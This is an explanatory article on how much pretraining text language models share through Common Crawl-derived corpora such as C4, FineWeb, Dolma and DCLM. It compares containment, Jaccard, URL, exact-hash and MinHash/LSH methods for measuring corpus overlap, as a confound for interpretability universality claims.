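# Measuring how much pretraining text different language models share

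## Common Crawl corpora, and why their overlap matters for comparing models

Developers pretrain a large language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens. Much of this pretraining corpus usually comes from web pages, and most of the web corpora that outsiders can inspect derive from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl, the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on filtered versions of the archive.

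Overlap between Common Crawl corpora complicates comparisons of what different models have learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained models work inside. They look for mechanisms, which are features, neurons, attention heads or circuits that do a particular job, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Sometimes they find the same mechanism in models from two developers. This may be evidence of universality, the claim that separately trained models learn the same mechanisms or representations, but the models may also be alike because both developers, even working independently, used the same web pages.

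Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of features, a list of recurring patterns that together reconstruct a model's internal activity, for four models of about a billion parameters each. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of data and design. The single dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that a separate dictionary for each model achieved. *SharedSAE* claims only that such a dictionary can exist for these four models, which is sensible given that some of their training data is unpublished. Llama and Gemma are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training data (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *DataComp-LM*). OLMo is a fully open model, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the parameters, training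 data and training code. Nobody outside Meta can therefore list the pages that a Llama model and an OLMo model have in common.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture A, its initial parameters θ and its dataset D. A comparison across model families changes A and θ, but how much it changes D is usually unknown. Overlap in D is a confound because researchers credit the similarity of two models to the task both perform, when the text both trained on could also produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists training data, along with size and architecture, among the factors on which convergence depends. It also distinguishes weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithm but encode it differently, from strong universality, where the internal encodings also converge. Shared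 training text could produce either kind of universality.

Corpus overlap is a more serious worry for some mechanisms than for others. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that the blog boilerplate "You can follow any responses to this entry through" was among the most common ten-token sequences in one web corpus. If two models both had a feature for that phrase, the likely explanation would be that both corpora contain a lot of old blogs. Subject-verb agreement is a much better candidate for universality, since a model would learn it from almost any large sample of English. Most mechanisms that interest researchers probably fall between these two cases.

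### What Common Crawl holds

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, and its archive of web pages collected since 2008 now exceeds 10 petabytes. Common Crawl adds a snapshot roughly once a month, each covering one crawling period. It announced that the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. Each snapshot comes in several file formats, including WARC files, which keep the full HTML that the web server sent, and WET files, which keep the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from it.

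The crawler ranks addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's link graph, so well-connected sites get higher priority. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) warns that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

Monthly Common Crawl snapshots differ considerably from one another. In August 2026, 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages crawled came from addresses no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a stable old page can be missing from the latest snapshot but present in one from three years ago. Snapshots share almost no identical content. Common Crawl compares them by Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size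 of their union, and finds values of about the same order as the 1% error in its estimates. The values are low partly because the test is strict. It compares content digests, which are fingerprints of everything on a page, so even a new date in the footer changes the digest.

Whole domains are steadier. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model the archive as repeated draws from an urn. In each round the crawler samples a fraction c of the urn; a fraction α of the contents then survives to the next round, and new items replace the rest. If all domains behaved alike, the share of one snapshot's domains that reappear Δt rounds later would be c · α^Δt, which shrinks towards zero. This simple model could not account at once for the recurrence of old domains and the discovery of new ones in the snapshots from 2020 to 2025. The fit improved with a persistent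 core, a fraction κ of the urn that never disappears and that every crawl captures:

g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt

Here g is the share that reappears, and c and α describe only the domains outside the core. The fitted κ is about 0.4, which implies that two teams that pick entirely different snapshots still start from many of the same sites, though not necessarily the same pages. This is plausible, although κ is a model parameter rather than a count, and the three researchers work for Common Crawl.

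### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a news article about a closed bridge was published online in 2018 and copied by a second news site. To enter a corpus, the article has to be in a Common Crawl snapshot, have its text extracted, pass filters for language and quality, and remain after deduplication. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes much the same steps for seven popular corpora, though the details vary a great deal.

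Teams first choose which Common Crawl snapshots to use. Google built C4 from a single snapshot. The Allen Institute for AI used 25 for Dolma, from early 2020 to early 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used all 96 then available for FineWeb, and the DCLM project, a university and industry collaboration, used everything before 2023. If the crawler fetched the bridge article only once, in 2018, the raw data for FineWeb and DCLM includes it, but the 25 snapshots chosen for Dolma do not. If the newspaper corrected the article and the crawler fetched it again, two teams may have different versions. If the crawler never fetched the article, no team that relies on Common Crawl has it, because later filtering can't recover it.

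Next the team turns HTML into plain text. According to Li and colleagues, C4 and the first version of Dolma use Common Crawl's ready-made WET text. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi instead ran the extraction program trafilatura on the HTML to build its RefinedWeb corpus, and Hugging Face also used trafilatura. The DCLM team used another program, resiliparse. These three methods turn the bridge article into three different strings. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that WET files keep too much boilerplate and menu text, so the WET version may open with the newspaper's navigation bar. The resiliparse version is likely to have line breaks between its sentences, a pattern Mansour and Heckel noticed in that program's output.

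These differences also affect the resulting models. When Li and colleagues applied identical quality filters after each extractor, models trained on trafilatura or resiliparse text scored at least 2.5 points higher on their core set of benchmark tasks than models trained on WET text. Document length can also vary between snapshots, because Common Crawl cut off pages at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since.

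Some filters keep or discard whole pages, while others remove individual lines and can leave a team with an edited version of an article. C4 uses both kinds. It keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark and drops short lines, which would probably remove the bridge article's headline, and it discards any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". The FineWeb pipeline blocks listed adult sites, requires an English-language score of at least 0.65, and applies text quality and repetition rules that DeepMind devised for an earlier corpus.

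Teams disagree most about whether to use trained models as filters. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues avoided using them to judge the quality of web pages in *Dolma*. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, considered them the key to a good corpus, and their full pipeline kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or about 1.6%. A plain local news report could easily satisfy FineWeb's rules but fail DCLM's classifier.

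The copy on the second news site matters when a team removes duplicates. C4's pipeline does this last, while the FineWeb and DCLM teams did it earlier and then filtered what was left. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues grouped documents that were at least roughly 75% similar and kept one from each group at random. Another team with the same two pages could keep the other one. Both corpora would then contain the bridge story under different web addresses, and a comparison of addresses would miss the overlap. C4's pipeline removes repeated three-line passages instead of whole documents, so a page can lose a paragraph and stay in the corpus.

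Penedo and colleagues also compared removing duplicates across all snapshots with removing them within each one. Deduplicating across all snapshots removed as much as 90% of the data in the oldest ones and left 4 trillion tokens, and the resulting model scored little better than one trained without any deduplication. Deduplicating within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave a better model, so they kept that method. An article captured in thirty snapshots can therefore appear thirty times in FineWeb but once in a corpus deduplicated across all snapshots, so two corpora that contain the same page may give it very different weight in training.

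### Which models trained on which corpora

The table pairs six corpora with models whose developers used them.

| Corpus | Material from Common Crawl | Model | Exact training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One snapshot | T5 (Google) | Yes |
| The Pile | Pile-CC, one part of a mixed corpus | Pythia (EleutherAI) | Yes |
| RefinedWeb | The entire corpus | Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Not confirmed |
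| Dolma | 25 snapshots, plus C4 and non-web sources | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Corpus public; version must be matched to the model |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | 1.71-billion-parameter test models (Hugging Face) | Corpus public; each model used a random sample |
| DCLM-Baseline | Filtered from all data before 2023 | DCLM 7B (DCLM project) | Yes, released with the model |

The first two rows are the most secure. Elazar and colleagues star any model that was not trained on the exact version of the corpus they examined, and T5 and Pythia have no star. Meta's first LLaMA has one because the corpus listed beside it, RedPajama, is an outside reproduction of LLaMA's data. Common Crawl confirms that RefinedWeb is paired with Falcon, and Li and colleagues give the corpus's size as 600 billion tokens, but neither source establishes that the Falcon models were trained on exactly that text. Soldaini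 and colleagues state that Dolma was used to train OLMo, and they document version 1.6 of the corpus. OLMo has since had several generations, so anyone who uses it to study overlap has to check which data each model was trained on.

C4 is one of Dolma's sources, so T5 and an OLMo model trained on the full Dolma mixture share pretraining text. Soldaini and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a page can appear in Dolma twice, once from C4 and once from the newer Common Crawl snapshots.

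### Three meanings of "the same data"

In the strictest sense, two models trained on the same data if the same documents went into both, as with T5 and OLMo. Even this is a matter of degree, because extraction and line filters change the text of a page. Published estimates of overlap also depend heavily on what counts as a match.

Two models can also train on different documents of the same kind. Many of the FineWeb test models trained on about 28 billion randomly drawn tokens, which is about 0.2% of the size of the finished 15-trillion-token corpus. Two independent samples of that size from the finished corpus would share only about 0.2% of their content, ignoring repeated pages. Measured by shared documents, the two training sets would be almost entirely different, but they would have the same mixture of topics, styles and formatting. It would therefore be odd to treat a mechanism found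 in both models as having survived a change of data. Penedo and colleagues relied on this similarity when they trained two models on different random subsets of each version of their data and averaged the scores to reduce sampling noise.

In the loosest sense, two corpora overlap if they come from the same upstream archive, but such corpora can still differ noticeably. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all derive from Common Crawl through broadly similar steps, yet Mansour and Heckel built a classifier that could tell which of the three a passage came from 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Corpora can also overlap without a common archive. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls, as Penedo and colleagues mention, and a popular page can easily end up in those and in Common Crawl. Every corpus built from Common Crawl inherits the crawler's bias toward well-linked sites and lacks whatever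 the crawler never fetched.

Each meaning needs a different test. Removing the shared documents from one of two corpora and retraining would show whether those documents were responsible for a shared mechanism. The remaining text would still be similar, so testing the effect of that similarity requires a different kind of corpus. To rule out the effect of how Common Crawl selects pages, a researcher would need text collected some other way.

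Whether training on similar kinds of text is a confound depends on how the universality claim is worded. Ognev and colleagues summarise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much-cited conjecture that models converge on a common representation, as a suggestion about models trained on similar data. That version assumes similar data, so finding it in both models doesn't count against the claim. It is a serious objection to the stronger claim that any capable language model must arrive at the same mechanism whatever text it learns from.

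## What to count: web addresses, whole documents or passages

Anyone with two complete corpora can measure their overlap, but first has to decide whether to count web addresses, whole documents or short passages. For the same corpora, this choice can change the result by a factor of several hundred. The result also depends on what the overlap is divided by.

### Containment and Jaccard similarity

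Treat corpora A and B as two sets of items. Containment is the share of A that is also in B:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The bars mean "number of distinct items in", and A ∩ B is the set of items found in both. Containment has a direction, because C(B, A) divides the same intersection by the size of B. Jaccard similarity divides it by the size of the union, so each pair has a single value:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

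In 1997, Andrei Broder and colleagues used both measures to compare individual web pages, treating each page as a set of word sequences (Princeton University, *Finding near-duplicate documents*). The formulas work equally well for whole corpora.

Suppose A has 1 million documents, all of which are also in B, which has 100 million. Then C(A, B) is 100%, while C(B, A) and the Jaccard similarity are both 1%. The Jaccard figure makes the corpora look almost unrelated, even though B contains all of A. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. This limit hardly matters when Common Crawl compares its monthly snapshots, since recent ones are all about the same size. Training corpora vary far more in size, so it is usually better to report containment in both directions.

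Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023), in *FinGPT*, compared two Finnish corpora that both derive from Common Crawl. One was mC4-Fi, the Finnish part of a multilingual version of C4, which draws on 71 crawls from 2013 to 2020. The other was their own CC-Fi, for which they searched every crawl from 2013 to 2022. They found 65% of the mC4-Fi addresses in CC-Fi, but only 29% of the CC-Fi addresses in mC4-Fi. CC-Fi must therefore have about 2.2 times as many addresses. The two containments also fix the Jaccard similarity:

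J = 1 / (1/C(A, B) + 1/C(B, A) − 1) = 1 / (1/0.65 + 1/0.29 − 1) ≈ 0.25

So 65%, 29% and 25% are all measures of the same overlap. Even if CC-Fi had contained every mC4-Fi address, the Jaccard similarity would have been only about 45%.

CC-Fi lacks 35% of the mC4-Fi addresses, even though Luukkonen and colleagues started from a wider range of crawls and tried to keep as much Finnish as possible. Their extraction and filtering presumably dropped some of the pages. Others may be in CC-Fi under a different address, because the team kept only one copy of each set of identical documents.

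### Matching web addresses

Comparing addresses is quick because it needs only a list of URLs from each corpus. Some corpora, including the Pile, don't have such a list, so nobody can compare the Pile with C4 this way. Even where the lists exist, address matching counts some text as shared when it isn't and misses some that is.

Counting shared web addresses overstates the overlap when the same address has different text in each corpus. Luukkonen and colleagues sampled 100,000 addresses found in both Finnish corpora and compared the 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words or tokens) on each page. Of the 5-grams in the mC4-Fi versions, 73% were also in the CC-Fi version of the same page, and 84% of those in the CC-Fi versions were also in the mC4-Fi version. These figures imply a Jaccard similarity of about 64%. If that is typical, many of these pairs would fall below the roughly 75% similarity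 that the FineWeb team aimed to catch when it removed duplicates, even though both versions come from the same page.

If shared pages are of average length, multiplying the two measurements puts about 47% of the mC4-Fi text (0.65 × 0.73) in the CC-Fi version of the same page, and about 24% of the CC-Fi text (0.29 × 0.84) in the mC4-Fi version. Luukkonen and colleagues concluded that the two corpora repeat each other less than their shared addresses suggest. This is clearly right for the matched pages, but they did not look for the same text at different addresses. Any such text would raise the total.

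The Finnish comparison can't separate changes to a page from differences in text extraction. A German project comes closer to doing so. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites made between 2012 and 2025. They publish addresses and metadata but no text, so in August 2026 they tested how many of the original pages a user could still recover with the same extraction software. They could download 36% of the sampled pages, but only 5% of the sample gave exactly the archived text, so the text was unchanged in about one in seven of the pages they could download. Some of the captures were more than a decade old, so this is a harsher test than comparing two corpora collected a year apart.

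Address matching understates the overlap when the same text sits at several addresses, as with the copied bridge article. This can happen even within one site. If a site switched from "http" to "https" between two crawls, a verbatim comparison counts every page on it as new. Elazar and colleagues found that 62.5% of the addresses in C4 begin with "https", against 87.6% in OSCAR, another corpus built from Common Crawl. Researchers can avoid this error by standardising the addresses first, though Idahl and colleagues did not.

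When several addresses return identical content, Common Crawl's software keeps the shortest or simplest as the main one and revisits the others less often, according to a mailing-list post, *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*. The address that ends up in a corpus can therefore depend on the snapshot.

### Matching whole documents

Exact matching compares the text of documents and ignores their addresses. To avoid storing and comparing billions of full documents, researchers run each one through a hash function to get a short fingerprint, like the content digests that Common Crawl compares. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint, and a good hash function very rarely gives different texts the same one.

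Exact matching is as strict as those digests, since an extra space prevents a match. Idahl and colleagues found an extreme case with PDFs. More than half of the PDFs they could still download were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. Yet only 36% of those identical files produced the stored text again, because the program that reads text from page images does not always give the same output. Exact matching would have counted the other 64% as different documents.

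Elazar and colleagues made the broadest exact-match comparison of open corpora, applying the MD5 hash function to the text of every document in ten of them. To check for accidental matches, they repeated the analysis with a different random seed, and the count for each of the more than 7 billion hashes stayed the same. Finding the duplicates within C4 took under nine minutes on one large rented machine and cost about $1.40.

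| Corpus | Contents | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Reproduction of GPT-2's training data | 8 | 8 |
| C4 | Web pages | 365 | 154 |
| mC4-en | Web pages, English part of mC4 | 3,929 | 2,703 |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 432 | 476 |
| The Pile | 22 selected sources | 211 | 286 |
| RedPajama | Reproduction of LLaMA's training data | 930 | 1,024 |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 11 | 60 |
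| peS2o | Cleaned version of S2ORC | 8 | 44 |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 2,320 | 30 |
| The Stack | Source code | 545 | 1,526 |

The largest overlaps reflect how the corpora were put together. Half of RedPajama's unique documents are also in C4 because RedPajama includes C4 as a component. The copy appears faithful, because 12,854 texts are common to C4, mC4-en and OSCAR, and the same number are common to those three and RedPajama. The Pile, RedPajama and The Stack share 592,364 documents because all three took code from GitHub. Half of OpenWebText's unique documents are in The Pile, which used OpenWebText as a source. One might expect a figure closer to 100%, so some of the text must have changed or been dropped.

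At the other extreme, S2ORC and peS2o have no exact matches, even though the Allen Institute for AI made peS2o by cleaning and filtering S2ORC. Exact matching fails to measure the content they share. Elazar and colleagues attribute the zero to differences in how the two corpora format the sections of a paper. The same explanation probably applies to The Pile and RedPajama, which both include papers from the preprint server arXiv but have no exact matches with either corpus.

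The result for C4 and mC4-en is harder to interpret. The crawls behind mC4-en include everything that went into C4. If mC4-en contained all of C4, C4 documents would make up about 9% of it. The measured overlap is roughly 1.6 million documents, which is 0.04% of mC4-en and about 0.4% of C4. Elazar and colleagues "speculate" that formatting is responsible, but they did not test this.

Filtering could account for part of the gap. mC4-en requires a language score of 0.96, compared with 0.7 for C4, and uses a different list of "bad words", so it probably excludes some pages that C4 keeps. But filtering can't explain why pages present in both corpora don't match. C4, mC4-en and OSCAR have 6,767,877 addresses in common, and even if all 12,854 of their shared texts come from those addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the pages have the same text in all three. Either the extracted text is formatted differently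 or the pages changed between crawls, since mC4-en has material from as late as August 2022. We can't tell which from hashes alone. Either way, 0.04% is a very poor estimate of how much content the two corpora share.

The largest overlap among three corpora is the 1,680,953 documents that C4, OSCAR and RedPajama have in common. Because RedPajama already contains C4, this is in effect the overlap between C4 and OSCAR, which were both filtered from Common Crawl. It amounts to less than 0.5% of the documents in either corpus. The figure is best read as a minimum, because it counts only pages for which two teams independently produced exactly the same text. It leaves out an unknown number of pages whose text differs between the corpora by only a menu item or a line break.

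Two methods tolerate small differences between texts. One finds near-duplicate documents, usually with MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents from short signatures. The other counts shared passages using an index of n-grams, so it also detects a paragraph quoted in an otherwise unrelated page. Both need much more computing than matching addresses, so shared addresses are a tempting shortcut.

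### Predicting shared text from shared addresses

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, tried to turn the shortcut into a formula. They crawled the Slovenian, Croatian, Bulgarian and four other South Slavic webs in 2021 and 2022, then again in 2024 to produce CLASSLA-web 2.0. They used their own crawler, not Common Crawl, and processed both versions in practically the same way, so differences in extraction hardly affect the comparison.

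The team counted two texts as shared if their sets of word 4-grams had an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 18% of the texts in version 2.0 were also in version 1.0, and 27% of the texts in version 1.0 were also in version 2.0. The percentages differ because version 2.0 has about 1.5 times as many texts as version 1.0.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues then compared the share of common texts with the share of common addresses for each of the seven languages. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.908), and the team fitted a line through them, giving the larger corpora more weight:

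text overlap = 1.347 + 1.216 × URL overlap

Both overlaps are percentages. If two corpora share 15% of their addresses, the formula predicts that they share about 19.6% of their texts. The slope is greater than 1, so comparing addresses tends to understate how much text these corpora share. It misses more shared text that moved or appeared at several addresses than it wrongly counts from pages that changed.

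The errors are small, ranging from 0.15 to 4 percentage points for the version 2.0 percentages, from which the team derived the line, and from 0.4 to 5 points for version 1.0. In both cases, they are smaller for the larger corpora. Version 1.0 is hardly an independent test, though, because it compares the same seven pairs of corpora in the other direction. The line also can't hold in general, because it passes 100% when the corpora share about 81% of their addresses. The team fitted it to corpora that shared only 11% to 24% of their texts, so applying it to the Finnish figure of 65% would mean extrapolating a long way, and to two corpora with different extraction methods.

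Idahl and colleagues reported both measures rather than predicting one from the other. For each document in RefinedGAW, they checked whether its address occurs in a reference corpus and, separately, whether a MinHash search finds a similar text there. They made the comparison only in one direction, from RefinedGAW to the reference corpus. The reference corpora were the German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs, which both derive from Common Crawl, and German Commons, which has no addresses to compare.

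Among German web pages in RefinedGAW, 6.2% have an address that is also in FineWeb2, and 11.3% have a possible text match there. For PDFs compared with FinePDFs, address matches are more common than possible text matches, at 16.9% and 15.6%. Of all the German documents, 88% have no possible match in any of the three reference corpora. The team takes this as support for the view that RefinedGAW adds material that broad crawls lack.

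The text figures count candidates returned by the search, not confirmed duplicates. When the team checked samples of candidates that were not already exact matches, 67% of the web pages and 59% of the PDFs had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. The share of German web pages with a near-duplicate in FineWeb2 is therefore probably between 8% and 11%, not counting any that the search missed. The South Slavic formula gives 8.9%, which is within that range. For PDFs it gives 21.9%, well above the 15.6% that have a candidate match. One likely reason is that two programs can extract different text from the same PDF.

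These percentages also depend on which documents are in the denominator. Of all RefinedGAW web pages, in any language, 5.1% have a candidate match in the German part of FineWeb2. The figure is 11.3% for pages labelled German and 16.5% for pages whose German label has a confidence score of at least 0.8.

### Counting documents or tokens

All the figures so far, apart from the 5-grams, give a short notice and a long report equal weight. A language model learns from tokens, so a document of 10,000 tokens has much more influence on training than one of 100. Containment can take this into account by giving each document d a weight w(d):

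C(A, B) = (sum of w(d) for documents in both A and B) / (sum of w(d) for all documents in A)

With w(d) = 1, this is the ordinary share of documents. Setting w(d) to the document's length gives the share of tokens. Multiplying that length by the number of copies in A gives the share of the text that a model is trained on in one pass through the corpus.

C4's share of RedPajama depends heavily on what is counted. C4 accounts for half of RedPajama's unique documents. If RedPajama contains all of C4 exactly once, C4 makes up about 39% of its documents when duplicates count separately, but only about 15% of its tokens, because the average C4 document has roughly 420 tokens and the average RedPajama document has 1,100. The token share is the more relevant measure of RedPajama's overlap with C4 for judging whether two models learned the same mechanism from the same text. Under the same assumption,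 the share of C4 that appears in RedPajama is 100% by either documents or tokens.

In other corpora, counting documents and counting words give nearly the same result. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that 82% of the texts in version 2.0 were new, and these contained about 81% of the words. The choice matters most when documents vary greatly in length and long ones overlap at a different rate from short ones. PDFs are 9% of the documents in RefinedGAW but 27% of the tokens. Among the German PDFs, 7% of those under 1,000 characters have a candidate match in FinePDFs, compared with 24% of those with 100,000 characters or more. The share of PDF tokens in matching documents is therefore probably higher than the 15.6% that Idahl and colleagues report for documents. Among web pages, the match rate peaks at medium lengths, so it is harder to guess whether weighting by tokens would raise or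 lower the figure.

Repeated copies can matter as much as length. Luukkonen and colleagues removed duplicates from mC4-Fi and CC-Fi separately and trained their Finnish models on both, so a page that survived in both corpora was in the training data at least twice. The Pile deliberately repeats some sources and contains Wikipedia up to three times. An exact-match count of unique documents counts a Wikipedia article shared by The Pile and another corpus once, but a model may train on it three times in a single pass through The Pile.

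## Finding near-duplicate documents with MinHash

MinHash estimates how similar two documents are, so it can match copies of a page that differ slightly. Many teams that build training corpora already use it to remove duplicates. With small changes, the same run can measure overlap between corpora, but the result depends on settings that vary widely between teams.

### From text to signature

Suppose two versions of the bridge article contain the sentences "The bridge is closed until May" and "The bridge is closed until June". The program starts by splitting each text into n-grams, a step that the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingling. Each sentence has four three-word n-grams. Three of these appear in both sentences, and the two sentences contain five distinct n-grams in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

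A hash function then gives each n-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each document. If "bridge is closed" gets the lowest number of the five, both sentences have the same minimum, because both contain it. If "closed until June" gets the lowest, the minima differ, because only one sentence contains it.

The minima therefore agree exactly when the lowest-numbered n-gram in the two documents combined is in both of them. A good hash function gives every n-gram the same chance of being lowest, so the probability of agreement is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of different ones:

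P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J(A, B)

This ignores the rare case where two different n-grams get the same number. In the example the minima agree with probability 0.6.

One hash function gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the process with k different ones. The k minima form the document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of the true similarity s, with a standard error of

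√(s(1 − s)/k)

For two documents with a Jaccard similarity of s = 0.8, the MinHash estimate from k = 128 hash functions has a standard error of about 0.035, so roughly two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.765 and 0.835. Halving the error takes four times as many hash functions. A signature has k numbers regardless of the document's length, so comparing the signatures of two books takes no longer than comparing those of two short notices.

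### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Even with signatures, comparing every pair of documents is too slow. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took five days for 3 million Common Crawl documents on a 32-core machine. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so at that rate C4's 365 million documents would take about 200 years.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of this work. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as candidates if they have identical numbers throughout at least one band. It can find such documents by sorting or looking up the bands, without comparing pairs. All r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r, so the probability that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

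1 − (1 − s^r)^b

This probability follows an S-shaped curve as s increases. It rises most steeply near s = (1/b)^(1/r), where a pair has roughly a 63% chance of becoming a candidate. Adding rows to each band moves the rise towards higher similarities, and adding bands moves it towards lower ones. Some pipelines treat every candidate pair as duplicates. Others compare the full signatures or texts of each pair and discard pairs whose similarity is below a threshold.

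### What the published settings catch

In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) used a method they call MixMinMatch to merge existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) built *Zyda-2* from four datasets, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational content. Two smaller projects also published their settings: *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish from before 1918, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026). The percentages below come from putting each project's bands and rows into the formula.

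| Project | n-grams | Bands × rows | Candidates at s = 0.7 | At s = 0.8 | At s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMinMatch | 5 characters | 14 × 8 | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Zyda-2 | 25 characters | 8 × 16 | 3% | 20% | 81% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 5 words | 8 × 8 | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| SomaliWeb | 3 words | 16 × 4 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

(For s = 0.8, *SomaliWeb v1* prints 98.4%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

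At a similarity of 0.8, MixMinMatch picks up about 92% of pairs. Zyda-2 picks up only about 20% because Tokpanov and colleagues were aiming for closer copies. They describe their threshold as roughly 85%, and their settings give a pair an even chance of becoming a candidate at a similarity of about 0.86. Using the same settings to measure overlap would miss about four out of five pairs at 0.8.

The 92% also overstates what MixMinMatch finally counts. Alrashed and Orabona check each candidate pair and keep it only if the similarity estimated from the signatures is above 0.8. When the true similarity is exactly 0.8, the estimate is about as likely to be below 0.8 as above it, so only about half of these candidate pairs are kept. Tokpanov and colleagues describe no such check, so the final rates at 0.8 are closer to 50% for MixMinMatch and 20% for their method. The SomaliWeb team compared the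 actual n-gram sets of each candidate pair, which takes more computing but removes the sampling error.

MixMinMatch and Zyda-2 also measure similarity differently, because MixMinMatch compares 5-character n-grams and Zyda-2 compares 25-character ones. Suppose two extractions of a 3,000-character page differ only in 20 well-spaced apostrophes, which are curly in one and straight in the other. Each apostrophe falls within five of the 5-character n-grams and 25 of the 25-character ones. If no n-gram repeats, the similarity is about 0.94 with 5-character n-grams and 0.71 with 25-character ones. MixMinMatch would almost certainly match this pair, while Zyda-2's settings would catch it about 3% of the time unless the pipeline standardised the punctuation first. Short n-grams also make unrelated pages look more similar, because pages in the same language share many common five-character strings.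 Overlap figures from MixMinMatch and Zyda-2 are therefore not directly comparable.

Cerebras, an AI chip company, used a threshold of 0.8 for *SlimPajama* (2023), a cleaned version of RedPajama. Its pipeline dropped very short documents from most sources, then removed punctuation, lowercased the text and split it into 13-grams. For example, it matched two copies of a blog post about hazing, only one of which included the headline and date. Existing open-source code could not handle a corpus of over a trillion tokens, so Cerebras rewrote the datasketch package to use less memory. The whole process took 2.5 days on 64 processor cores and removed 49.6% of the bytes.

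The SlimPajama announcement doesn't give the number of hash functions or bands, so the threshold alone can't tell us how many pairs the run missed. Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *LSHBloom*, describe a standard way to choose the bands for a threshold T, by minimising two errors:

false positives = ∫ from 0 to T of [1 − (1 − s^r)^b] ds

false negatives = ∫ from T to 1 of (1 − s^r)^b ds

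For T = 0.8 and 128 hash functions, this method gives nine bands of 13 rows each. If Cerebras used those values, a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.8 had about a 40% chance of becoming a candidate. The integrals also weight every similarity equally, although nearly all pairs in a real corpus have a similarity close to zero, so a setting that looks balanced by this measure can still produce many more errors of one kind than the other.

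### When two extractions of one page don't match

Suppose one team extracts 500 words from the bridge article and another extracts 800, because its program also keeps the menu, related headlines and reader comments. Even if the longer version contains every word of the shorter one, their Jaccard similarity is at most about 500/800, or 0.63, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects the pair. Using more hash functions wouldn't solve this, because it only makes the similarity estimate more precise.

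Two texts can reach a similarity of 0.8 only if the shorter is at least 80% as long as the longer. If boilerplate makes one copy of an article more than 25% longer than the other, the match will therefore be missed. This could easily happen between C4 and FineWeb, which use different text extractors. A near-duplicate count for two such corpora is probably too low, although it will be much closer to the true number than an exact-match count.

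Lowering the similarity threshold helps MinHash find more duplicates. Khan and colleagues tested several thresholds on scientific papers, where the duplicates were either the same paper parsed by different programs or randomly shortened copies. A threshold of 0.5 gave the best balance between finding duplicates and avoiding false matches, but MinHash still found only 70% to 90% of the duplicates. They used single words as n-grams, and papers have less boilerplate than web pages, so 0.5 may not be right for Common Crawl, where it would probably also match different pages that share a long template.

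Testing for containment is a more direct way to find shared text that a Jaccard threshold misses. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that only 418 of 298,102 documents in the Polish corpus were removed using MinHash. In a sample of 2,944 of the remaining documents, 180, or about 6%, were at least half contained in the training data. The two figures measure different things, since the matching half of a sampled document can come from several training documents. Still, the gap suggests that a Jaccard threshold can miss a good deal of shared text.

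It is also possible to calculate containment from MinHash results if the program stores the number of distinct n-grams in each document:

|A ∩ B| = (|A| + |B|) · J / (1 + J)

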